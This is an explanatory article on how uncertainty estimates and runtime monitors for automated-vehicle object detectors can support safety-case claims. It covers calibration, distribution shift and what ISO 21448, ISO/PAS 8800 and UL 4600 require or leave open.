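# Whether uncertainty estimates can carry weight in perception safety cases

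## What a perception safety case and an uncertainty estimate are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many developers of automated vehicles write one before they let a vehicle drive itself on public roads. Part of it covers perception, the software that turns camera images, radar returns and laser scans into a list of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. That software relies heavily on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and make mistakes that nobody can list completely in advance. Many designs therefore add an uncertainty monitor, which uses an estimate of how likely the network's output is to be wrong and rejects the output or slows the vehicle when the estimate crosses a threshold. Whether such a monitor can support a safety case depends on what the estimate means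 and what evidence a sceptical reader needs.

### The safety case and its readers

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the safety case back to British rules of the 1980s that required operators of hazardous chemical sites to explain in writing how they controlled the risk of a major accident. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is whatever the developers can show to support a claim, such as test results, hazard analyses or software inspections. The argument connects the two, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one.

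In Wagner and Carlan's template, the broadest claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developers built it. A claim several levels below might be that the detector finds pedestrians within 50 metres on dry urban roads often enough for the vehicle to stop in time. A perception engineer could support this claim with a test on labelled recordings, but would still have to argue that the recordings resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive, which is often the weakest step.

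The engineers who develop the system write the safety case, and an independent assessor judges whether it holds. The best-known criteria for that judgement are in Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, which prescribes no particular design process. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor may work for the same company as the developers and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. People from the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. A claim about a neural network's uncertainty estimates can therefore pass an audit with every document in place and still be wrong, so much depends on how hard the developers have tried to refute it themselves.

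On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must submit a documented safety case showing that the system presents no unreasonable risk, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. In Canada manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the new rules will bind them only after Canada has written them into its own law. Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), reported that they were expected to do so about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. A United Nations (2026) notice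 shows that the regulation for countries with type approval was still a draft on 28 July. According to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. Authorities that take this approach have to judge whether a manufacturer's arguments about perception are convincing.

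### From a sensor frame to a list of objects

An object detector processes one frame at a time, such as a camera image or a single sweep of a laser scanner. From each frame, the network computes candidate boxes, often thousands, at many positions and sizes. Each candidate has coordinates and a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the developers' list, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Most candidates lie on road, sky or walls and score close to zero. A filter drops every candidate whose score falls below a reporting threshold chosen by the developers. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also loses more real objects.

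The remaining candidates still include duplicates, because one pedestrian usually produces several overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set fraction. Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step. The detector's output is a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a score. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame, estimates how fast each object moves and can keep following an object through a short gap in detections. The planner then uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed.

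Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and the network places three candidate boxes on her with pedestrian scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.21. A reporting threshold of 0.3 removes the box at 0.21, duplicate removal deletes the box at 0.55, and the remaining detection goes to the tracker. A moment later a lamp post hides half of her, and the best candidate scores only 0.27. The output now contains no pedestrian, so she is a missed object, meaning a real object with no matching detection. A monitor that works on the finished list of detections has no score for her. A monitor with access to the raw candidates could still find the 0.27, but if the network had placed no candidate on her, there would be no score to find.

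### What a monitor can read

The cheapest estimate is the detector's own score, which costs no extra computation. Many detectors obtain it from the softmax function, which takes the network's raw value *a* for each class *c* and converts the whole set into positive numbers that add up to one:

*v*(*c*) = exp(*a*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*a*(*k*)), with the sum running over all classes *k*.

*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) gives one minus the winning class's score as the most naive measure of uncertainty. It also mentions the gap between the two highest scores, where a narrow gap suggests doubt. The scores tend to be too high because training labels assign all the probability to the correct class, which rewards the network for pushing its winning score towards 1 even when the image is ambiguous. One way to correct this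 is to divide the raw values behind the scores by a constant, called the temperature, which engineers fit on separate data. For example, raw values of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes produce a top score of 0.87. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 lowers the top score to 0.67 without changing the order of the classes.

Another kind of estimate measures how much several predictions for the same frame disagree. Engineers can train several networks on the same task and compare their boxes, or they can run a single network several times while randomly switching off some of its internal connections, a technique called dropout sampling. A detection looks reliable if a pedestrian appears in nine of ten passes with much the same box each time, but not if she appears in only three. Both methods need extra computing power and time, which are scarce in a vehicle, as Aravantinos and Schlicht point out.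 Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

Some detectors predict each box's position and a spread around it, for instance that the near edge of a car is 18 metres away, give or take 0.4. Developers train such a network with a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that penalises both large errors and wide spreads. Without the penalty on wide spreads, the network could predict a huge spread everywhere. The spread describes how precisely the detector has located an object, not whether the box contains one.

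Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, for example from blur or a half-hidden cyclist, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. According to Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a single network can report aleatoric uncertainty if its developers train it with a suitable loss, but epistemic uncertainty needs an additional source of information, such as the repeated sampling described above. They add that some uncertainty, such as ontological uncertainty about things the developers' categories leave out, may escape measurement at the level of the model or even the whole system.

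Measures of unfamiliar input are another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They compare the network's internal activations on the current frame, or on one region of it, with those produced by the training data, and flag the input when the distance is large. However, Abrecht and colleagues remark that not every rare case is difficult, even one that never came up in development, so such a monitor may slow the vehicle for harmless novelties. It may also miss a detector failure in an ordinary-looking scene.

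The last kind is a frame-level error predictor, a second model trained on records of the detector's past mistakes to estimate how badly the detector is doing on a whole frame. Because its output is not tied to any single box, it can in principle carry information about objects the detector missed, as can a measure of how unfamiliar the whole frame is. However, the predictor is also a learned model, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that a neural network's uncertainty estimates are subject to the same generalisation errors as its other predictions.

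### Calibration and shift

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, of 1,000 detections with a score of about 0.9, about 900 are correct. Calibration describes groups of detections, so it does not identify which 100 or so are wrong. A detector that gave every detection a score of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a monitor, because no threshold could separate its correct detections from its incorrect ones. Calibration in this sense also counts only the boxes that the detector reported, so a pedestrian with no box does not affect it.

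Shift is a difference between the data engineers used to fit a model or set a threshold and the data the vehicle encounters in use. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two sources of it. The first is change over time, such as the seasons, fashion, new kinds of vehicle and the ageing of the sensor. The second is development data that differed from the road from the start, because the developers used another camera, synthetic images or recordings from another region. Either source can undo calibration. For example, predictions scored 0.9 that were correct nine times in ten on the development data may be correct seven times in ten on a wet November evening, although the scores look the same as before.

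Abrecht and colleagues also object to reading softmax scores as probabilities at all. Softmax divides a total of one among a fixed list of classes, but some objects on the road belong to none of them. An overturned trailer still gets scores for car, cyclist and pedestrian, and one of those scores may be high.

These worries entered automotive safety engineering through catalogues of safety concerns. In January 2020, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, a group at the supplier Bosch, published *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. It listed nine concerns about deep learning in perception, the fifth of which was unreliable confidence information. The group cited findings that networks trained in the usual way are overconfident, and that networks with a common type of activation function can produce arbitrarily high scores on inputs far from the training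 data. They still thought confidence information was useful because, although it does not solve the perception problem, it allows established safety measures such as giving more weight to a parallel sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing over to a driver. In 2023 Abrecht and colleagues, including several of the same people, expanded the list to fourteen concerns and put uncertainty among those that stem from the networks themselves. Both catalogues predate ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI safety. They record what experienced engineers considered dangerous, but do not measure how well present-day detectors are calibrated.

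### How a weakness becomes a hazard

A vehicle can behave dangerously even when every part works. The older automotive standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software bug. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases where the system does what its developers built it to do, but this is not good enough for the situation. Abrecht and colleagues build their catalogue on the chain of cause and effect set out in ISO 21448.

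The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, an unnoticed weakness in the system. A triggering condition, which is a specific feature of a scenario, activates it. The affected component then produces a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency, and this may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a type of stop sign that was absent from the training data. The network's inability to generalise to such signs is the functional insufficiency, and meeting one on the road is the triggering condition. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the vehicle drives into the junction without stopping. If the network had mistaken the sign for another one that requires a stop, the output would still have been wrong, but the vehicle would have stopped. Perception errors therefore do not always lead to hazards,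 and a safety case needs an argument that links the two.

Very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output. In another of their examples, the detector misses an ordinary stop sign because the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker designs to mislead the network. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar sign types might catch the unknown sign but miss the patch. Evidence that a monitor works under one triggering condition is therefore only weak evidence that it works under another.

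An uncertainty monitor acts late in this chain, after the wrong output and before the vehicle responds to it. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare it to the diagnostic circuits that safety engineers add to hardware. Engineers first list the faults that matter, then build something that detects each one while the system runs, then decide how the system should react. The list has to be specific. A missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a car mistaken for a pedestrian and a heading that is wrong by up to ten degrees are all separate faults. Each fault either occurs or does not, so the continuous uncertainty value is only a means of detecting it. They therefore think the most promising course is to stop asking whether the value is realistic and to measure the share of faults that the thresholded monitor catches, which the hardware standard defines as diagnostic coverage.

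The proposal avoids some hard questions about what a score of 0.9 means, but it is still exposed to distribution shift. Engineers measure coverage on test data, and the figure applies on the road only as far as the test data represent driving conditions there. The hardware analogy is also limited, because diagnostic circuits normally guard against random failures, whereas software fails systematically, in the same way each time it receives the same input. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that a neural network behaves as if it failed at random, since a pedestrian who shifts slightly in the image can vanish from the output for reasons nobody can trace. That holds for two similar frames, but less well for a vehicle that drives for ten minutes into low sun, where one triggering condition is present in every frame and the network's failures, and any failures of the monitor to flag them, occur together.

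### Two things that go by the name of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" has two uses in this field. An uncertainty estimate is a number expressing doubt about one output, such as a single box in a single frame. The assessor's uncertainty is doubt about whether the claims in the safety case are true and whether the evidence is enough to show it. Wagner and Carlan describe the arguments in safety cases as usually inductive, meaning that the premises give some support for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Some doubt therefore remains even with the best argument. Wagner and Carlan also apply the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to this doubt in discussing claims about residual risk, the risk left after all the safety measures.

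An assessor's confidence in a perception system can differ sharply from the confidence the system reports. A detector may report pedestrians in night rain with scores of 0.98 when the developers have hardly any labelled recordings of night rain, which gives the assessor good reason to doubt them. In fog, the monitor may flag two out of three frames as uncertain, and the vehicle slows to a crawl. If the developers have tested this response in many separate fogs and it worked each time, the assessor can be fairly comfortable despite the high uncertainty.

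An average score of 0.98 does not measure how far anyone should trust the safety case. The uncertainty estimate enters the argument only through a claim about it, for example that the monitor flags at least a stated share of missed pedestrians within a stated distance and under stated conditions. The assessor's doubt is about that claim, and it shrinks or grows with the evidence. Wagner and Carlan observe that this doubt is still considerable at release, when there is little data yet for the safety performance indicators (quantities that developers measure in operation to check whether a claim still holds). The doubt can also return later. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A claim that the monitor's threshold suits the vehicle's camera may be true when the assessor accepts the argument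 and false two years later, after the lens has aged. The argument is then still valid but no longer sound.

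## Establishing what ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 permit

Three documents matter most when a perception safety case rests partly on an uncertainty monitor. ISO 21448 covers the risk that the whole vehicle poses when every part works as designed, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the artificial intelligence inside the vehicle, and UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. All three leave room for such a monitor, but the developer has to show that it works.

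Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) bind a developer only if the developer claims to conform to them or a customer or approval authority requires them. Even then, only some of the text is binding. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex labelled "informative" gives guidance on applying the document but adds no requirements. A sentence on calibration therefore carries far more weight in a numbered clause that uses "shall" than in an informative annex.

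Anyone who registers with the publisher can view UL 4600 online for free, but ISO sells ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 includes only the contents list, foreword and introduction, which show what the document covers and which annexes are only informative, but not how the clauses read. People without a copy of the ISO texts depend on summaries by those who have one. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) summarises the clauses that bear on uncertainty thresholds. Its paraphrases are short, so an engineer who writes a claim against a clause should check the clause's wording in a purchased copy.

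### ISO 21448: the risk of the whole vehicle

ISO published ISO 21448 as a full international standard in 2022, three years after a provisional version with the same number. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings. That includes both emergency braking in an ordinary car and fully driverless operation.

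The central requirement of ISO 21448 is that the residual risk of the driving function meet acceptance criteria at the vehicle level. According to Patel and Jung, an acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion.

Suppose a manufacturer fears that its vehicle will brake hard for a car that does not exist, and that the driver behind will run into it. With invented figures, the manufacturer accepts at most one such collision in 10 million hours of driving. If one false emergency stop in 100 ends in a collision, the vehicle may make at most one false stop in 100,000 hours. To show this by driving alone, the manufacturer can assume that false stops occur independently at a constant rate *r*, so that the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

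exp(−*r* × *T*).

With *r* at one in 100,000 hours, this chance falls to 5% when *T* reaches about 300,000 hours. The manufacturer could therefore choose 300,000 hours without a false stop as its validation target. If the fleet meets that target, the manufacturer has evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate is below the limit.

A performance target limits how often a single element, such as the detector, may err. Patel and Jung observe that ISO 21448 uses the term without defining it, so developers must decide what to count and derive the target's value. In the invented case, if the tracker and planner make an emergency stop for one in 1,000 false cars reported ahead of the vehicle, the detector may report such a false car once in 100 hours.

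A monitor can help bring a detector within its target by rejecting doubtful detections. ISO 21448 allows developers to use one but leaves them to convert the vehicle's risk into a threshold for the monitor, which is difficult. The target in Patel and Jung's study limits the false acceptance proportion, the share of wrong detections among the accepted detections in a frame, averaged over frames. If every frame holds ten accepted detections and the detector processes ten frames a second, a limit of 0.01 still allows about one wrong box a second. Many of those boxes will lie beside the road or vanish in the next frame. Relating one wrong box a second to one false car ahead in 100 hours therefore requires an argument about the tracker and the planner. Patel and Jung do not derive a limit from an acceptance criterion, because they regard that step as part of the vehicle-level argument.

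ISO 21448 also requires developers to evaluate how the system, including the monitor, responds to triggering conditions. Spray from a lorry, for example, may produce a false box, and the monitor reduces risk by rejecting it. But spray may also make the laser returns from a real car so ragged that the monitor rejects the car, which contributes to the hazard. Developers who add a monitor to deal with one triggering condition therefore have to search for conditions that cause the monitor itself to make mistakes. A memory fault that changes the monitor's stored threshold falls under ISO 26262 instead.

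A developer who wants to apply a test result in a different environment might look to the example of a statistical argument in Clause C.6.3.2, but Patel and Jung report that the example assumes one environment and does not state what holds in another. This gap matters even after a great deal of driving. If it rained during 5% of the manufacturer's 300,000 hours, the fleet drove 15,000 hours in rain. Having no false stops in those hours shows only that the rate in rain is below about one in 5,000 hours, which is twenty times the rate the manufacturer accepts.

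If the acceptance criterion applies to the vehicle's total risk, a poor result in rain is tolerable when rain is rare, but only while the mix of conditions stays the same. Suppose the limit is 1 false stop per 100,000 hours, and the true rate is 0.5 in dry weather and 8 in rain. With rain 5% of the time, the average is 0.875, which meets the limit. In a city where it rains 25% of the time, the same vehicle averages 2.375. Developers also have a separate duty to evaluate the response to triggering conditions, even if the vehicle meets the total-risk criterion. Patel and Jung infer from ISO 21448 that developers have to test whether a threshold chosen under one condition still meets the target under another. The inference is sound, but they do not claim that the standard requires any particular statistical test.

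Under ISO 21448, a developer may claim that the vehicle, with the monitor running, responds acceptably to a named list of triggering conditions. The developer may also claim that the monitor keeps the detector within a target derived from the vehicle's accepted risk. Good test figures for the monitor do not establish either claim unless the developer has derived that target.

### ISO/PAS 8800: safety requirements on the monitor itself

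ISO 21448 briefly covers machine learning in Annex D.2. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on that annex and adds guidance on safety requirements for machine learning, on safety analysis and on evidence. ISO published the 172-page document in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that it can publish faster and with less consensus than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related systems that use AI technology in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Nearly all current object detectors are deep neural networks, so perception engineers can expect general principles from it rather than detailed instructions.

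ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, AI has too many applications with too many different safety requirements, and the state of the art moves too quickly. It concentrates on principles for building a "project-specific assurance argument", meaning the part of the safety case that concerns the AI elements of one particular vehicle. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the perception team has to get the accepted risk, and any limit that follows from it, from that work.

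#### When the monitor counts as a safety mechanism

The guidance covers every use of AI to which developers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements. It mentions two such uses, performing the driving function and serving as a safety mechanism. An object detector performs the function, and a second network that predicts the detector's mistakes is a safety mechanism if the safety case relies on it.

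A frame-level error predictor that only picks out recordings for engineers to look at later has no safety requirement to meet, because nobody's safety depends on it while the vehicle drives. If the same predictor slows the vehicle, and the safety case relies on that slowing, the developers have to state what the predictor must achieve and show that it does so. They also have to analyse how the predictor itself fails, even though it is there to compensate for the failures of another learned component.

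A threshold on the detector's own score is a less obvious case, because the comparison is ordinary code that established software methods can handle, but the score comes from the detector. The safety case therefore relies on one network both to find the cars and to give its mistakes lower scores than its correct boxes. A single weakness, such as too few training recordings of rain at night, can make it fail at both. A careful assessor will challenge a developer who presents such a monitor as an independent second line of defence.

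#### Requirements, targets and thresholds

Clause 9.5 covers how to derive safety requirements for supervised machine learning (training on labelled examples). It addresses the need for refined requirements, managing uncertainty (9.5.2), defining the input space more precisely, restricting output insufficiencies, and metrics, measurements and threshold design (9.5.5). Threshold design comes late, which fits good engineering practice because developers first decide which errors matter and over which inputs, then set the threshold.

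Two of these headings are easy to over-interpret. "Uncertainty" in a clause about deriving requirements may mean the developers' own doubt about whether they have specified the right thing, rather than a number that a network computes. "Threshold design" may mean setting the value a test metric must reach, not the run-time threshold at which a monitor rejects a detection. A safety case that cites 9.5.2 or 9.5.5 in support of a monitor should therefore quote the sentence it relies on, because the clause title alone is poor support.

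Clause 8.6, part of the clause on assurance arguments, covers quantitative targets and qualitative arguments together. For a monitor, the quantitative part might be that it caught 95% of the wrong detections in a test. The qualitative part then has to cover why the test recordings resemble the roads in the ODD, why the labels are trustworthy, and what happens to the other 5%. These explanations do not follow from the 95% figure, and they would still be needed if it were higher.

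The informative Annex B of ISO's August 2024 draft describes "assurance claim points", which mark places in the argument where the developers add a separate justification for confidence. The draft gives one example each for an assumption, a step of inference and an item of evidence. A developer could put such a point at the assumption that the monitor's calibration data represent wet roads, and the justification there would address the assessor's doubt about the claim.

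#### What the document offers on uncertainty estimation

Clause 10.5 gives examples of architectural and development measures, and Annex G covers such measures in more detail over about fifteen pages. The examples are not binding, and neither is Annex G, which is informative. A developer who estimates uncertainty can cite the annex as recognised practice, but the annex does not require uncertainty estimation.

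The August 2024 draft lists the measures individually, though the final text may differ. Its only subclause on the subject is G.4.4, "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models". At most about a page long, it has room to introduce the techniques but little room to explain how to prove that a calibrated score stays calibrated. The draft places G.4.4 among the training safety measures, next to subclauses on robust learning and transfer learning. Out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those in the training set) and distributional shift have their own subclauses, G.3.2 and G.3.3, and G.5.1 covers monitoring of a changing environment.

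The list separates calibration, which engineers do to a model before release, from monitoring, which happens on the road. An uncertainty monitor belongs to both categories. Its developers have to show that the estimate was good when they fitted it and that the conditions under which they fitted it still hold, so they need more than one measure from the list.

Clause 14, on measures during operation, includes technical safety measures in 14.6.2, and a run-time monitor would fit naturally under that heading. The clause also covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and the re-training and re-approval of models. Re-training can make the evidence for a threshold-based monitor out of date, even if the monitor's code is unchanged. For example, suppose a threshold of 0.3 separates correct from wrong boxes in one version of a detector. The re-trained version may spread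 its scores differently, so the same threshold would reject different detections.

#### The duty to report a partial result

Patel and Jung report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify when an AI system fulfils its safety requirements only for a limited part of the input space, and to report this to those who develop the encompassing system. This requirement bears directly on most uncertainty monitors. A supplier that builds the detector and its monitor therefore cannot supply an average figure without disclosing the conditions behind it.

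Suppose the supplier finds that the monitor keeps wrong detections within the limit in dry weather but not in rain. The supplier has to tell the vehicle manufacturer, which can then take rain out of the ODD, restrict what the vehicle does in rain, or add a measure in tracking, sensor fusion or planning. If the supplier has spare data, it could also set a separate threshold for rain, but the vehicle would then need a rain signal, and the safety argument would have to cover errors in that signal.

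More often, the supplier has only a handful of recordings in rain, which show neither that the monitor meets the limit nor that it fails. Patel and Jung recommend treating such a condition as not verified, and a supplier that follows them will report it together with the failures. If suppliers could instead argue that they had found no partial fulfilment and so had nothing to report, they would report least on the conditions they had tested least, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

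ISO/PAS 8800 also lists nearly identical frames split between the training and test data as a lack of independence, which limits how much any test result for a monitor can prove.

### UL 4600: criteria for the safety case

UL 4600 instead covers the safety argument for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, and UL (2020) published it without performance or pass/fail criteria. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel behind the standard, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

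Each clause consists of a requirement followed by prompt elements, which are topics that the safety case has to consider. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, a firm that helped to draft the standard, describe them as ready-made hazard lists that make a team ask whether it has thought of each item. UL (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add whatever else their vehicle and its ODD require. A safety case that answers every prompt about sensors but does not consider the monitor's own errors is therefore incomplete.

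Developers must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. They may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle's ODD excludes snow, but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip. The developers therefore argue that the vehicle can end the trip safely by stopping in its lane. They also argue, with evidence, that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the added risk of occasional stops to be acceptable.

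The same reasoning applies to an uncertainty monitor that stops the vehicle in fog. The developers have to show that the monitor reacts to fog before the detector becomes dangerous, that stopping in the lane is safe enough, and that the stops are not too frequent. If the monitor stops each vehicle once per 200 hours of driving, a fleet of 500 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day will make about 25 stops a day. Each stop has traffic behind it, so a developer who presents every stop as the safe choice has left out part of the risk.

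#### Perception and machine learning

The third edition of UL 4600 covers sensor data that may be inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or misleading. It also covers flawed or biased training and test data, imprecise simulation models, and changes in surrounding objects and their behavior over the vehicle's life. Several of these problems can affect an uncertainty monitor at once. Biased training data can make a detector confidently wrong, biased test data can hide this, and a new kind of delivery robot on the pavement can cast doubt on last year's calibration.

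UL describes UL 4600 in its summary as technology neutral and states that it covers the validation of functions based on machine learning. A developer does not need to have an uncertainty estimate, but a developer who relies on one needs to support it with an argument and evidence, like any other part of the safety case.

The edition matters when quoting UL 4600 on perception and machine learning. UL (2019) released the voting draft of 13 December 2019 for personal use, and a copy is on the Internet Archive. Its content is largely identical to that of the first edition. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the Section 8 requirements for sensors and object tracking, as well as the requirements for the safety case, hazards and assessment. An assessor working to the third edition therefore has no reason to accept the 2019 draft's wording on perception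 without checking it against the current clause.

#### What UL 4600 leaves out

UL 4600 does not define how much risk society should accept. It also does not compare the severity of different kinds of accident, which it classes as an ethical question. Both omissions matter when developers set a monitor's threshold, because changing the threshold trades unnecessary braking against missed road users. UL 4600 can require developers to explain that tradeoff, but it does not specify how many errors of one kind offset an error of the other.

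Some monitors respond by calling on a human, but UL 4600 excludes from its scope any credit that a safety argument takes for a person's driving or supervision. If a vehicle is supposed to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether it gives ten seconds but not whether ten seconds is long enough. A developer can therefore use UL 4600 to argue that the monitor triggers the handover correctly, but needs another basis for claiming that the handover makes anyone safer.

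UL 4600 allows developers to take credit in a safety case for conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and more generally to combine different standards for different subsystems. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared after UL 4600's third edition, but developers can include evidence produced under it in the same safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such documents.

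According to the same unofficial guide, a UL 4600 assessment report states how far the developers have met the standard's requirements but does not contain the safety case. The developers also need not reveal technical information to the public or to any third party. An outsider who learns that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore knows that someone independent examined the argument, but may not know the monitor's threshold, its test data or its failures in rain.

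### Editions in force and related documents

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current. ISO reviews its international standards at least every five years, so a review is due by 2027. ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, and ISO's April 2026 record listed it as published. A PAS is initially valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once. ISO must therefore decide by December 2027 whether to extend the document, convert it into a more permanent one or withdraw it.

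A June 2026 store listing shows the third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. According to the unofficial guide, updates were expected every year or two, and the gap is already longer than that. The guide also says that developers may use an older edition and still claim conformity for a reasonable transition period. A claim of conformity should therefore name the edition, especially if it concerns perception, because the 2022 changes were in that area.

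ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, after ISO/PAS 8800. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. For a monitor, the annex links the AI element to the system that drives the vehicle, a link that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to make.

Two other efforts deal specifically with uncertainty estimation. DIN SPEC 92005 is a German cross-industry specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, have a joint project on the same subject. The project text published by BSI, the British standards body, describes uncertainty quantification as one of the building blocks of AI safety and notes that high-quality estimates can support better run-time monitoring. It also notes a lack of standards for applying the methods in practice, and it starts with shared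 terminology.

Even a common vocabulary would help, because suppliers use "confidence", "score" and "uncertainty" for different quantities. But developers would still have to use the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 to work out how many wrong detections are acceptable, for example for a vehicle driving in Munich in November. That number depends on the vehicle, its speed and its other sensors.

### Claims that developers may want to make

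In the table, "required" means that a developer who conforms to the standard has to establish the claim where it applies. "Permitted" means that the developer may make the claim but has to support it. "Silent" means that the standard gives no basis for the claim, because it contains nothing on the point or because the point is out of scope. A silent standard does not forbid the claim, but the developer has to find all of the support elsewhere.

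| Claim in the safety case | Standard | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's residual risk meets the acceptance criteria. | ISO 21448 | Required | The criteria apply to the whole vehicle, with the monitor included. |
| The developers have evaluated the system's response to triggering conditions. | ISO 21448 | Required | The response includes correct detections that the monitor rejects. |
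| The monitor keeps the detector within its performance target. | ISO 21448 | Permitted | The developers define the target and derive it from the vehicle's risk. |
| A target met in dry weather is also met in rain. | ISO 21448 | Silent | The example in Clause C.6.3.2 assumes one environment. |
| A learned monitor meets safety requirements of its own. | ISO/PAS 8800 | Required | This applies when the safety case relies on the monitor. |
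| The developers have reported the conditions in which the monitor falls short. | ISO/PAS 8800 | Required | Patel and Jung describe this duty for requirements met in only part of the input space. |
| The developers calibrated the scores or quantified uncertainty. | ISO/PAS 8800 | Permitted | The August 2024 draft lists the measure in Annex G, which is informative. |
| A particular calibration error is small enough. | ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Silent | Neither document sets such a figure. |
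| Keeping fog out of the ODD creates no unacceptable risk. | UL 4600 | Required | This applies when the developers exclude fog, including fog that arrives during a trip. |
| The estimate is good enough to support the argument. | UL 4600 | Permitted | The standard prescribes no technology, and the developers supply the evidence. |
| A driver who takes over when the monitor triggers will avoid the accident. | UL 4600 | Silent | The driver's contribution is out of scope. |

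## Stating the claim and placing the monitor in the vehicle

The standards let developers decide what to claim for an uncertainty monitor, and that decision largely determines how much evidence they need. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of requirements practitioners might set for uncertainty estimates. One, for an automated vehicle, is to "contribute to defensive driving". Another, for a factory's inspection system, is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect. A test can refute the factory's requirement but not the vehicle's. Sicking and colleagues therefore advise developers to turn their requirements into measurable acceptance criteria before they choose an estimation method.

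### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that the estimate helped engineers find weak spots during development. They might collect the frames on which the detector was least certain, notice that many show people on electric scooters at dusk, and add such recordings to the training data. If the estimate is wrong, they label the wrong frames and overlook some weak spots, but nothing in the vehicle reacts to the estimate. The safety case needs only a record of the weaknesses and test results for the corrected detector. If the engineers also claim that the uncertain frames contained all the weak spots, they would also have to label a random sample of the frames on which the detector was confident and count the errors.

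A monitor that removes wrong detections can cause harm on the road by accepting a false car or rejecting a real cyclist. The evidence therefore has to include the false acceptance proportion and retention, the share of correct detections that the monitor keeps. Suppose a test contains 50,000 correct pedestrian detections and retention is 98%, so the monitor discards 1,000 of them. If these are single frames of many different people, the tracker can fill the gaps. If they are 20 consecutive frames of each of 50 people, the vehicle loses each person for two seconds at ten frames a second. Retention is the same in both cases, so developers also need to report how the rejections cluster.

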